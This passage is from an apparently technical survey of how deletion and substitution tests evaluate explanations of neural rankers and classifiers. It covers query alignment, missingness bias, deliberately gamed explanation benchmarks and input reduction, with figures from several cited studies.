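If every alignment fails the sufficiency test in the same 700 cases, and the pass rates in the other 300 are again 80% and 10%, good alignments score 0.24 and random ones 0.03. The gap is still 21 points, but now a good method looks bad. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude, wrongly on both counts, that the alignments contain nothing superfluous but leave out most of the evidence.

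### What the experiment found

For each case, Kim and colleagues recorded whether each of the two alignments passed the test and which one the test ranked higher. A yes-or-no test ranks one alignment higher only if it passes and the other fails. Otherwise the two tie.

| Yes-or-no test | Exact match passes | Random passes | Prefers exact match | Prefers random | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, deletion | 98% | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
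| Necessity, substitution | 92% | 33% | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| Sufficiency, deletion | 83% | 6% | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Sufficiency, substitution | 97% | 16% | 81% | 1% | 18% |

The necessity test was close to useless under deletion. Random alignments passed it 87% of the time, and it could not distinguish the two alignments in 87% of the comparisons. Kim and colleagues define a test's coverage as the share of cases in which it prefers one alignment. Using substitution instead of deletion raised the necessity test's coverage from 13% to 68%, and nearly all of the new preferences were for the exact match.

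Substitution only partly fixed the necessity test, since a third of the random alignments still passed. Kim and colleagues suspect that some of the substituted queries were also too unlike the originals, so the ranker rejected everything for them. The test must also be easier to pass because one successful substitute is enough.

The experiment almost certainly tested substitution necessity by removing words from the whole document, as in the formula given above, although the paper's printed formula removes the sample from d_t alone (and leaves w out of the first term). In the sufficiency results, random alignments plus w reached the threshold in only 16% of cases. If the ranker had been given only what was left of those alignments plus w, it should have rejected at least about 84% of them, and those rejections would count as passes, but the reported pass rate is 33%.

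### How often did the assumption fail?

Kim and colleagues write that the assumption often fails, but they don't report how many times the ranker rejected the full sentence for the shortened query. The omission is surprising because this was one of their questions and their measures already included the scores they needed.

The other reported results allow a rough estimate of how often the assumption failed. The exact match passed deletion necessity in 98% of cases and won the comparison in 13%, so both alignments must have passed in about 85%. In those cases, the ranker rejected the sentence for the one-word query after a few random tokens were removed. Those tokens seldom matter much, so the ranker had probably rejected the full sentence too. The assumption therefore seems to have failed in roughly 85% of the cases with one-word queries. The true figure could be lower if some sentences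 were so short that removing any word changed the label.

The sufficiency results are harder to explain. In the invented case, every alignment failed sufficiency, but in the experiment 83% of exact matches passed it under deletion. If the rates in the table cover the same cases, then in at least 70% of them the ranker accepted the matching word alone as a document for the one-word query, yet rejected the sentence the word came from with a few random tokens removed. So the ranker could respond to one-word queries. It may treat an exact copy of the query as a very strong match, while a whole sentence contains mostly other words. This is a guess, but it would explain why deletion hurt necessity so much more than sufficiency.

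### Common words and rare words

Kim and colleagues also tested longer parts of the query. They divided each query by inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for words that few documents contain. In "Where is SIGIR 2022", "SIGIR 2022" is the high-idf span and "Where is" the low-idf span. The pass rates for exact-match alignments were:

| Yes-or-no test | Low-idf spans | High-idf spans | Single words |
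|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, deletion | 21% | 74% | 83% |
| Sufficiency, substitution | 75% | 91% | 97% |
| Necessity, deletion | 88% | 64% | 98% |
| Necessity, substitution | 90% | 73% | 92% |

The low-idf spans show the same pattern as the invented case. Under deletion, 88% of the alignments pass the necessity test, but only 21% pass the sufficiency test. Under substitution, 75% pass the sufficiency test.

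A pass rate of 75% isn't obviously better than 21%. The Madrid sentence doesn't contain "where" or "is", so an exact-match alignment for "Where is" has nothing to select. Even in a sentence that contains "is", selecting that word would miss the place. Kim and colleagues expected exact matches to work less well for these spans. A good test should therefore reject many of these alignments. Substitution avoids many rejections, but nobody marked which alignments deserved to pass, so the rise from 21% to 75% doesn't show that the ones it passes are right.

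The high-idf spans have the lowest pass rate for deletion necessity, 64%. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower rates on longer spans to query words that don't appear in the document. Another reason here may be that "SIGIR 2022" is a normal search, and the ranker probably still accepts the document for it. If so, the test can fail an alignment for good reason instead of passing nearly everything, and the lower rate is a sign that it was working better.

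### The limits of the yardstick

The comparison assumes that exact matches matter more than random words. That is safe enough on average, but it favors tests that pick out shared words. The alignment that motivated the study pairs "Where is" with "Madrid", which share no words. The experiment therefore gives little direct evidence that substitution would pick "Madrid" over "held", which is what a user of such a test would most want to know.

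Substitution also loses almost all of its advantage with continuous scores, which produce practically no ties. Deletion necessity then ranks the exact match higher in 85% of comparisons, against 86% for substitution, and both versions of sufficiency do so in 97%. For necessity, most of the broken ties are cases where the sentence's score for the shortened query is already near zero, and removing the matching word pushes it slightly closer to zero than removing random words does.

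These tiny differences contain information, since they favour the exact match far more often than chance would. But they come from a ranker that has already rejected the document, so they may reflect how it handles word overlap in odd inputs more than how it handled the original query. Kim and colleagues conclude that their measures are mostly too weak to judge whether a single alignment is good or bad, but can rank two methods of producing alignments. That seems right for methods as different as exact matching and random choice, but two serious methods would differ by much less.

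They also tried an older measure that leaves all the words in place but blocks the network's direct connections between query words and document words, except for the aligned pairs. It rated exact matches better than random alignments in 50% of cases and worse in the other 50%. The random alignments it rated better contained an unusual number of full stops and question marks, perhaps because the network uses those tokens to combine information. Blocking the connections also never changed the ranker's label. Indirect connections stay open, because each word can still exchange information with other words in the same query or document and with the special tokens that mark the parts of the input. A test of alignments can therefore fail even when it avoids creating strange text.

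### Leaving the query alone

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to leave the query intact. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Four of their six text datasets pair a query with a document, and in those four they never replaced query words, reasoning that the query usually indicates how the model should process the document.

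Because this rule keeps the query fixed, a deletion test can't identify alignments. It can show that "Madrid" matters for "Where is SIGIR 2022" as a whole, but not which part of the query it answers. That is enough for many purposes, such as when a developer wants to check whether a ranker relied on the right sentence.

Keeping the query whole still leaves open what should replace the missing document words. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, studied this question with DeepSHAP, an attribution method that compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input. For images, the reference is often a black picture. There is no obvious equivalent for a document, so they kept the query the same and tried five kinds of reference document:

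- tokens outside the ranker's vocabulary
- very common words
- words with little connection to the query's top results
- a random document from outside the top 1,000 results
- a random document from near the bottom of those 1,000

They explained the top three results for 50 difficult queries, using three neural rankers that predate BERT. The sets of words that DeepSHAP selected with different references overlapped by less than 50% in most cases. For the query "cult lifestyles" and a news report about clashes at a Nigerian university, for instance, DeepSHAP selected "cult" with every reference, but "fraternities" or "household" with only some. No reference was best for all three rankers. Fixing the query therefore prevents the "Where is" problem, but the explanation still depends on which reference the tester chooses.

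### Removing a word from both sides

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It explains a whole list of results by giving each word a Shapley value, a share of the credit calculated by a method from game theory. If words are added one at a time, starting from none, a word's value is the average change in ranking quality when it is added, taken over all possible orders. When a word is absent, RankSHAP leaves it out of the query and every document.

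Many of these steps use shortened queries. Suppose the query is "Where is SIGIR 2022" and the word of interest is "Madrid", which appears only in a document. The full query is present when "Madrid" is added only if all four query words were added earlier. Each of these five words is equally likely to come last, so this happens in one-fifth of the orders. In the other four-fifths, the value of "Madrid" is calculated from rankings for incomplete queries, such as "Where is". For a query of n different words, the full query is present in 1/(n + 1) of the orders, so the share is smaller for longer queries.

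RankSHAP does not need the strict form of the persistence assumption, because it measures the order of the documents and has no relevance threshold. But it has a similar problem if "Where is" alone makes the ranker sort documents by how well they explain that phrase. The effect of adding "Madrid" on that order then has little to do with the original search.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested RankSHAP on BM25 and on rankers based on BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They sorted the documents by the total value of the words in them and compared the result with the ranker's own order, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and random attributions score around zero. For the top ten documents from MS MARCO, RankSHAP scored 0.59 on the BERT ranker and 0.60 on the Llama 2 ranker, while the best rival method scored 0.45 and 0.44. So the values contain information about the ranking despite the shortened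 queries. The comparison doesn't show how much those queries distort the values, because every method masked words in the same way. Running RankSHAP again with the query held fixed would test this directly.

### Training a model on partial queries

Both studies by Kim, Rahimi and Allan also appear in Kim's (2024) dissertation, *Extracting Token-Level Semantic Matching in Text-Pair Classification Tasks*. The dissertation starts from the hypothesis that a model that can judge pairs of texts must also have some ability to solve the word-level problems involved. The ranker's response to "Where is" does not refute this hypothesis, because the ranker may well match "Where is" with places, but only when the rest of the query shows that the user is asking for one.

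In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues therefore stopped giving partial queries to the original ranker and trained a second model, PaRM, to handle them. They split each training query in two, so "Who is Plato" becomes "who is" plus a placeholder, and a placeholder plus "Plato". Each half gets its own version of the document, in which placeholders replace words that received little attention from the original ranker when it processed that half. The number of words left in the document varies at random from one to all, so training covers many different fragments. PaRM scores the two halves separately and is trained so that the sums of the two scores differ between relevant and non-relevant documents by as much as the original ranker's scores do.

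A second round of training teaches PaRM to score single pairs of words from 0 to 1. The training uses BM25, which normally gives a document zero credit for a query word it lacks, and replaces that zero with PaRM's score for the best alternative word in the document. Kim and colleagues then scored a billion pairs, combining 10,000 query words with 100,000 document words, and kept the 553,864 that scored above 0.1. They call the result a relevance thesaurus.

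Some thesaurus entries pair related words that exact matching misses, such as "car" with "vehicle" (0.68) and "when" with "24th" (0.33). The scores for "when" paired with different years also dip around 2015, roughly when MS MARCO was built, probably because the current year is seldom a useful answer to a question about when something happened. In further experiments, the team found the same bias in full rankers, including some that weren't used to train PaRM. This is better evidence than PaRM's scores alone, because the team tested a prediction from the thesaurus on complete rankers.

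To see how well the thesaurus describes the original ranker overall, they added it to BM25 and compared the resulting scores with the ranker's for the top 1,000 documents of each query. Adding the thesaurus raised the correlation from 0.484 to 0.580. On a collection of other search datasets, the average correlation rose from 0.507 to 0.630. These clear improvements still leave much of the ranker's behaviour unexplained. The thesaurus also gives a pair of words the same score in every query, so it can record that "when" goes with dates, but not that a particular date belongs to a particular event.

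PaRM gives sensible scores to partial queries because, unlike the original ranker, it learned from them. An explanation based on its scores therefore describes PaRM directly, and it describes the original ranker only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

### Rankers built on large language models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and many search systems now use large language models to reorder their results. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the shortened-query experiment on such a model. The closest is RankSHAP, which removed words from the queries given to a Llama 2 ranker. Chowdhury and colleagues report how well the attributions reproduce the model's rankings, but not how removing the words affected relevance.

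Recent studies of rankers mostly leave the query whole or work inside the network. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) compares three large language models with BM25 and other baselines on fixed sets of documents, and finds that the language models do not simply match words. Its queries are complete sentences from news summaries. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) scores the words of a query by importance, then passes all of them to a language model, which rewrites the query and can clarify the low-scoring words. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) uses activation patching, which swaps internal values of the network between two runs, to find the components that respond to repeated query words. *Xetrieval* (2026) explains relevance scores with a shared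 dictionary of learned features, and tests how much the selected features influence those scores.

It is hard to predict how a large language model would respond to "Where is". It might treat the query as an unfinished question and rate any document that names a place as relevant, which would satisfy the persistence assumption. It might also reject every document because the query doesn't specify what to look for. The outcome could easily depend on the instructions in the model's prompt. This would be easy to test on a model like the Llama 2 ranker, which already returns a score for each document. A tester would have to choose a threshold for relevance, shorten the queries, and count how many relevant documents fall below the threshold.

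## Does the score fall because evidence is missing or because the input is strange?

Researchers have long objected that a deletion test doesn't show how much of the fall in score is due to missing evidence and how much to an unfamiliar input. As recently as 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* criticized methods that explain a model by altering its input, on the grounds that the altered inputs are out-of-distribution.

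### Removing pixels at random

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how large this effect can be using a ResNet-50 image classifier and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 76.68% of unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

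Next they trained new copies of the network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way. These copies classified 63.53% of altered test photographs correctly, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information to classify most of them. The retrained networks' accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower than a normal network's on normal photographs, whereas the original network had lost 76 points.

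The 63-point difference between the two cannot safely be attributed to strangeness alone, because the retrained networks may have learned to use patterns that the original network ignored, such as the overall layout of colours. If the original network relied on fine texture, then removing nine pixels in ten did destroy its evidence, even though other evidence for the right answer remained. The experiment measures how much information the photographs still contain, whereas a deletion test is meant to identify what one particular network used.

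The result is still a strong reason not to treat a steep fall in accuracy as a success. An explanation that took accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% would look excellent if nobody had tried random pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that three popular attribution methods seemed to work in the ordinary deletion test, but were no better than random once they retrained the network for each method.

### Useless features that the model needs

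Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features, and its label is positive if a hidden number z is above zero. They generated the features as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four features contain any trace of z. The number η is a disturbance that affects all the features at once and is roughly ten times as strong as the signal. The last term is a little separate noise in each feature.

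They fitted a linear model and removed features in three orders: the true order of importance, a random order, and the true order reversed. The reversed order removes all 12 uninformative features first, so it should be the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking too, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

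A smaller version of the formula shows why this happens. Take three features and ignore the separate noise:

x₁ = z/10 + η, x₂ = η, x₃ = η

The linear score 10x₁ − 5x₂ − 5x₃ equals z because the disturbance cancels out. If z is 1 and η is −2, the features are −1.9, −2 and −2, and the score is −19 + 10 + 10 = 1, which is positive and correct. Replacing x₂ with its average value, zero, changes the score to −19 + 0 + 10 = −9 and flips the label. A model retrained without x₂ could use 10x₁ − 10x₃ instead, which gives −19 + 20 = 1 again.

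x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label, but the original model can't cancel the disturbance without it. Hooker and colleagues treat the ordinary deletion test's result as an error. That is fair if a ranking should reflect which features are informative about the label. If it should reflect what the trained model did, the test correctly showed that the 12 features mattered, but it wrongly made them look like a good first choice.

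The altered input is also strange, because a large disturbance appears in x₁ and x₃ but not in x₂, a combination that never occurs in the data. The deletion therefore removes something the model used and makes the input out-of-distribution in the same step. It is hard to see what measuring the two effects separately would mean here.

### Is there any ambiguity about a single model?

Hase and colleagues reject the usual way of stating the problem. They argue that when a given trained model's confidence falls, the cause is clearly that the tester replaced some features. Asking what the model would have done if its training data had included such inputs is asking about a different model.

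They are right about the reduced input, but the tester usually wants to know how the model treated the words in the original input. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish errors in measuring a fixed target from the choice of target, and the same distinction helps here. The deletion score is an exact measure of how much the probability falls when these words are masked, but it may be a bad measure of how far the model treated them as evidence.

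Hase and colleagues also want to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, but for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data about which features count for or against a decision. Hase and colleagues call an explanation that reflects something else "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. They argue that ordinary deletion scores are misaligned because the scores depend partly on the model's prior (its tendencies before it learns from the data) and on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

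Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, the tester replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder. Every reduced input is then the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. The model could not have learned from the dictionary how to label it, so its answer comes mostly from the random seed, the prior and the training settings.

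Suppose that two copies of this model differ only in their seed and agree on every word in the dictionary. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for the mask token | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "positive" for "excellent" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fall when the mask replaces "excellent" | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "negative" for "dreadful" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
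| Fall when the mask replaces "dreadful" | 0.48 | 0.88 |

For copy B, "excellent" seems hardly to matter, even though the input contained nothing else. Each fall accurately records what that copy did, but the difference between the copies comes entirely from an answer that neither learned.

Deleting words from a longer text is a less extreme case, because the remaining words still constrain the output. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the seed also affects a network's answers to ordinary inputs, but the training data limit how much those answers can vary. Hase and colleagues base their argument for the seed's influence on how networks learn, and leave measuring its size to future work.

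They do show that the scores change a lot when reduced inputs become familiar. They trained a second set of BERT models on the usual texts plus copies with most of the words removed at random. They then tried many random rationales and kept the best. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia, the best comprehensiveness averaged 55.78 points out of 100 for the ordinary models and 31.62 for the specially trained ones. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, sufficiency worsened from −1.54 to 15.38. They think that when fragments are unfamiliar, a search more easily finds one that pushes confidence to 0 or 1.

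Part of the change probably comes simply from the training labels. Every reduced training text kept its original label, even if it had lost the decisive words, so training rewarded the models for giving the same answer after the deletion. That would lower comprehensiveness even if the strangeness of the inputs had not affected the original scores.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

A model may respond to unfamiliar inputs in a systematic way even if training never taught it how to handle them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that image classifiers err in a consistent direction when parts of an image are removed, and called the effect missingness bias. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed increasing numbers of patches. For a ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. They compared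 it with a vision transformer of similar size, which processes an image as a set of patches and can run on an incomplete set, so they could leave the removed patches out altogether.

As more black squares were added to the image, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, it classified a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

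Blacking out patches of an image removes evidence for one class, but it also adds evidence for another, since a grid of black squares looks rather like a crossword. This second effect doesn't depend on whether the patches mattered.

The ResNet also changed its label quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. This would refute the persistence assumption for that network if those patches contained none of the evidence it used. But the salience ranking came from the network's gradients, and Hooker and colleagues had found gradient heat-maps no better than random at locating informative pixels. The kind of mistake is better evidence against the assumption than the speed of the change, because removing the evidence for a flatworm would not in itself make "crossword" a likely label.

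In another experiment, they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks' lists of the other objects changed. The ResNet's lists changed more than the transformer's. Some change is reasonable, since a person swinging an arm may help a network recognise a tennis racket, but that applies to both networks.

The bias can prevent a deletion test from distinguishing a model's own explanation from a random ranking. Jain and colleagues tested the ResNet with four rankings of patches, taken from its own LIME explanation, the LIME explanation of a copy with a different seed, the transformer's LIME explanation, and a random ordering. All four flipped the ResNet's labels at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own LIME explanation flipped labels fastest, the explanation from a copy with a different seed came second, and the ResNet's explanation and the random ranking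 had little effect.

A faulty test, faulty explanations or both could have produced the tie on the ResNet. LIME also works by masking patches, so its explanations may have been poor to begin with. When the team tried eight masking colours, the patches that LIME picked out for the ResNet agreed between colours hardly more than random choices would.

Painting patches black also did less harm to the transformer than to the ResNet, though it did more harm than leaving them out. The size of the problem therefore depends on both the model and the removal operator.

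Transformers are affected too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" after irrelevant patches are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the answers towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. The paper also studies a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on medical exam questions, and tree-based models on tables of patient data.

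Their measure of the bias, which Jain and colleagues introduced, compares how often the model chooses each class before and after masking. If q_c is the share of full inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p_c is the share of masked inputs, then

missingness bias = sum over classes c of p_c × log(p_c / q_c)

Suppose a model calls half of the full scans healthy, but 90% of the masked ones. Using natural logarithms, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero whenever the shares don't change, so the measure can miss serious damage. If masking made the model swap every label, it would still call half the scans healthy, and the bias would be zero. The measure can also count a legitimate change as bias, since a scan with the tumour masked does look healthier.

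Sridhar and colleagues removed much of the skew without changing the model. They collected its raw class scores z for masked inputs and fitted a correction, Wz + b, using the same matrix W and vector b for every input, so that the corrected answer matched the model's answer to the full input. Accuracy on masked inputs did not fall. If such a simple correction works, much of the skew must be a regular shift that is similar across inputs, rather than the loss of the decisive evidence in each scan. But the fitting treats every change of label as a mistake, even when masking hid the tumour, so a low bias after correction is partly a result of how the correction was fitted.

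### A model built to score well

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced an effect similar to missingness bias, which arises by accident, to see how far they could raise ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving any explanation. Their paper, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, is named after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

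They put a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. The wrapper's main part is a detector, a second BERT model that sorts each incoming text into one of 2n + 1 cases, where n is the number of labels. With two labels, the five cases are a real text, a rationale for "positive", a rationale for "negative", the leftovers of a text whose label was "positive", and the leftovers of one whose label was "negative". They trained the detector on three versions of each training text: the whole text, only the 10% of tokens that the explanation method ranked highest, and the text without those tokens.

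The wrapper passes real texts to the original classifier and returns its output unchanged. For other inputs, it returns a probability of 1 for "positive" if the detector classifies the input as a rationale for "positive", and 0 if the detector classifies it as a positive text with the rationale removed. For the film review that scored 0.7 in full, this raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7.

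The table gives the comprehensiveness they measured with and without the wrapper. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up the network's gradients along a path from an empty reference input to the real one.

| Source of the rationale | Film reviews | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
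| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Performance on real texts stayed the same on both datasets. It fell by up to 1.5 points on two of the other three datasets Hsia and colleagues tried, presumably because the detector misclassified some real texts as reduced. The detector's accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8%. Even a text that has lost only a tenth of its tokens is usually easy to tell from a real one, so any model could in principle treat the two differently in an ordinary deletion test.

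Sufficiency improved less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had less room to improve on the film reviews, where the unwrapped classifier's average confidence was already 85.8% on the rationale alone. Without the rationale, the classifier's average confidence was still 77.7%, far above the ideal of zero.

There is a ceiling on what the wrapper can achieve. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both measures. With m(x) and r as before, the total is

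[m(x) − m(x without r)] + [m(r alone) − m(x)] = m(r alone) − m(x without r)

Both remaining terms are probabilities, so the total cannot exceed 1. For the review with a probability of 0.7, comprehensiveness can reach at most 0.7 and reversed sufficiency at most 0.3. With LIME on BoolQ, the wrapper raised the total from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00.

The term m(x) cancels out, so once the rationale and the predicted class are fixed, the combined score depends only on the model's outputs for the two reduced inputs, not on its output for the full input. A wrapper that doesn't change the model's outputs on real texts can therefore control the score almost completely.

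The wrapped and unwrapped models handle real film reviews in the same way, with the same explanations, but the wrapped model scores 0.89 and the unwrapped model scores 0.18. Behaviour on real inputs therefore does not determine the score. This holds even if, as Hase and colleagues could reply, 0.89 is accurate for the wrapped model because removing the tokens does destroy its confidence.

These figures don't estimate how inflated published scores are, because no one trains a normal classifier to recognise leftovers. A random baseline might not expose the trick, even though 0.65 for random tokens is absurdly high. Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each explanation method, and a detector trained only on LIME's rationales might mistake the leftovers of a random deletion for a real text. The random baseline would then stay low, and LIME would look even better.

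### Searching for the best possible score

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, also optimise the deletion score, but they change the explanation rather than the model. A deletion curve depends only on the order in which the tester removes the parts, so the best explanation by this standard is the order that gives the best score. An image of 49 patches has too many orders to try them all, and they prove that finding the best one is NP-hard. They use simulated annealing, a search that swaps pairs of patches and sometimes accepts a worse order early on to avoid getting stuck. On images divided into only 16 patches, where they could calculate a limit on the best possible score, the search came very close to that limit.

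The method is called TRACE. The main score is the area under the probability curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. On a ResNet-18, TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8, depending on what filled the removed patches. The best of eight attribution methods scored between 16.2 and 17.4.

A gap this wide could mean that attribution methods miss much of what the network uses, or that the score measures something other than how well they find evidence. Two of the experiments support the second interpretation, at least for small patches. When Wang and Wang searched only for the fastest fall in probability, the heat-maps made sense with 16 large patches but became noisy with 196 smaller ones. They attribute the noise to the search exploiting out-of-distribution inputs, since removing a few meaningless small patches was enough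 to corrupt the image.

In the other experiment, they deleted patches at random and varied only their size, from single pixels to squares of 32 by 32. For the same total area, smaller patches made the probability fall faster. The strangeness of the input is a more likely cause than missing information. Scattered deletions might remove more information than compact ones because they damage every part of the image, but here they covered no more than about 15% of it, and Hooker and colleagues' retrained networks kept most of their accuracy with 90% of single pixels gone.

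Some explanation methods produce heat-maps that highlight scattered pixels, and others highlight a solid region. If the tester removes the same number of pixels for each, the score should fall further for the scattered heat-map for reasons unrelated to evidence, so the comparison between methods would be skewed. Removing random single pixels would be a fair baseline for the scattered heat-map but not for the solid one.

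Wang and Wang prefer to remove the least important patches first. A good order then keeps the probability high for as long as possible, so breaking the image no longer improves an explanation's score. The bias remains, but it now counts against explanations instead of for them, as in the sufficiency test.

The TRACE paper presents its method as the explanation people implicitly ask for when they rely on deletion scores. It also warns that every such measure has some explanation that maximises it, and that researchers should ask whether they want that explanation.

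### Trying to separate the two causes

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that choosing a removal operator for images involves a trade-off between taking away the evidence and keeping the input normal, because the fillings that remove information most effectively also push images out of distribution faster.

Another approach is to use complete, realistic inputs as a reference. *DECAF* (You, 2026) starts with a pair of images that differ in one respect, such as two photographs of the same dog against different backgrounds. It replaces both with the same uninformative image, then reveals matching parts of each photograph step by step and records the difference between the classifier's two scores at each stage. If the complete photographs get nearly the same score, the background made no real difference, and any gap along the way counts as "fragility". If the final scores differ, earlier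 gaps in the same direction as the final one count as "evidence", and gaps in the opposite direction count as "contradiction".

You applied this to 72 models on ImageNet-9, a dataset that places the same objects on different backgrounds. Changing only the way the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence component barely moved, while fragility more than quadrupled. Most of the increase came from image pairs that the models treated almost alike when shown in full, so a tester who looked only at the total response would have greatly overestimated the importance of the background.

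The method works best when both complete inputs are real. A tester can also create the second input by deleting part of the first, but then the reference may be as strange as the inputs it is used to check. Fragility alone does not show that out-of-distribution inputs are the cause, as You also cautions. A model may react strongly to a half-revealed image because the image is close to the boundary between two classes, or because the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

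## Can a prediction survive when the evidence is gone?

A model can also keep its label on a reduced input from which no reader could work out the answer. The persistence assumption doesn't rule this out, since it covers only cases where the evidence remains. But a tester who infers from an unchanged label that the evidence remains will be misled in such a case. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) produced many such cases in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using a procedure they call input reduction.

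### Cutting a question down to one word

Input reduction starts from a common importance score. Let f(y | x) be the probability of the model's original answer y for the input x. The importance of word i is then

g(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Feng and colleagues estimated this from the model's gradients, which is faster than running the model once for every missing word. The procedure is:

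1. Score every remaining word.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on what is left. If the answer is the same, return to step 1.
4. If the answer has changed, put the last word back and stop.

They also used beam search to find even shorter remnants. The search tries removing any of the five least important words, instead of always removing the least important one, and follows several partly reduced versions at once.

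They tested one model on each of three datasets and shortened only part of each input. They shortened the question in SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, and in VQA, where the questions are about images. In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened the second sentence. The shortened text averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 2.30 on VQA and 1.50 on SNLI.

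In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor gave Tesla money to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to "did". The model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

In another example, the paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model still answered "Stanford University". The probability it assigned to the answer's starting position rose from 0.90 to 0.92, and was 0.93 when only "Where did practice Super?" was left.

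To check that the remnants were meaningless to people, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a further test, workers saw the original with two fragments of equal length, one from input reduction and one made by removing random words, and were asked which fragment they preferred.

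| Task | Human accuracy, full input | Human accuracy, reduced input | Preferred to random fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |

The SQuAD accuracies measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages. The models' answers did not change because the procedure stops before they can, so the human results are more informative. Workers mostly found the remnants no better than random fragments, although they still recognised many of the contradictions.

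### Overconfidence and shifting importance

Feng and colleagues mainly blamed overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probabilities to the right answers to real questions, but doesn't train it to have low confidence on fragments. They doubted that overfitting late in training was the cause, because input reduction worked just as well on copies of the SQuAD model saved earlier.

They also found that importance scores can change sharply after each removal. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word after the first removal but the least important after the second, so it was removed next. A series of cuts can therefore end in nonsense even if each one removes the word that matters least at that moment. For the same reason, the words that a heat map highlights in the full question may be very different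 from the words that remain.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, dispute that overconfidence explains the short remnants. They repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, pretrained models of a type that other researchers had found to be better at estimating their own uncertainty. If overconfidence were the cause, these models should have needed longer remnants. But SQuAD questions still shrank from an average of 11.54 words to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet. In 85% of cases BERT was more confident on the remnant than on the full question. The procedure makes this result more likely, because at each step it removes the word whose absence leaves confidence highest.

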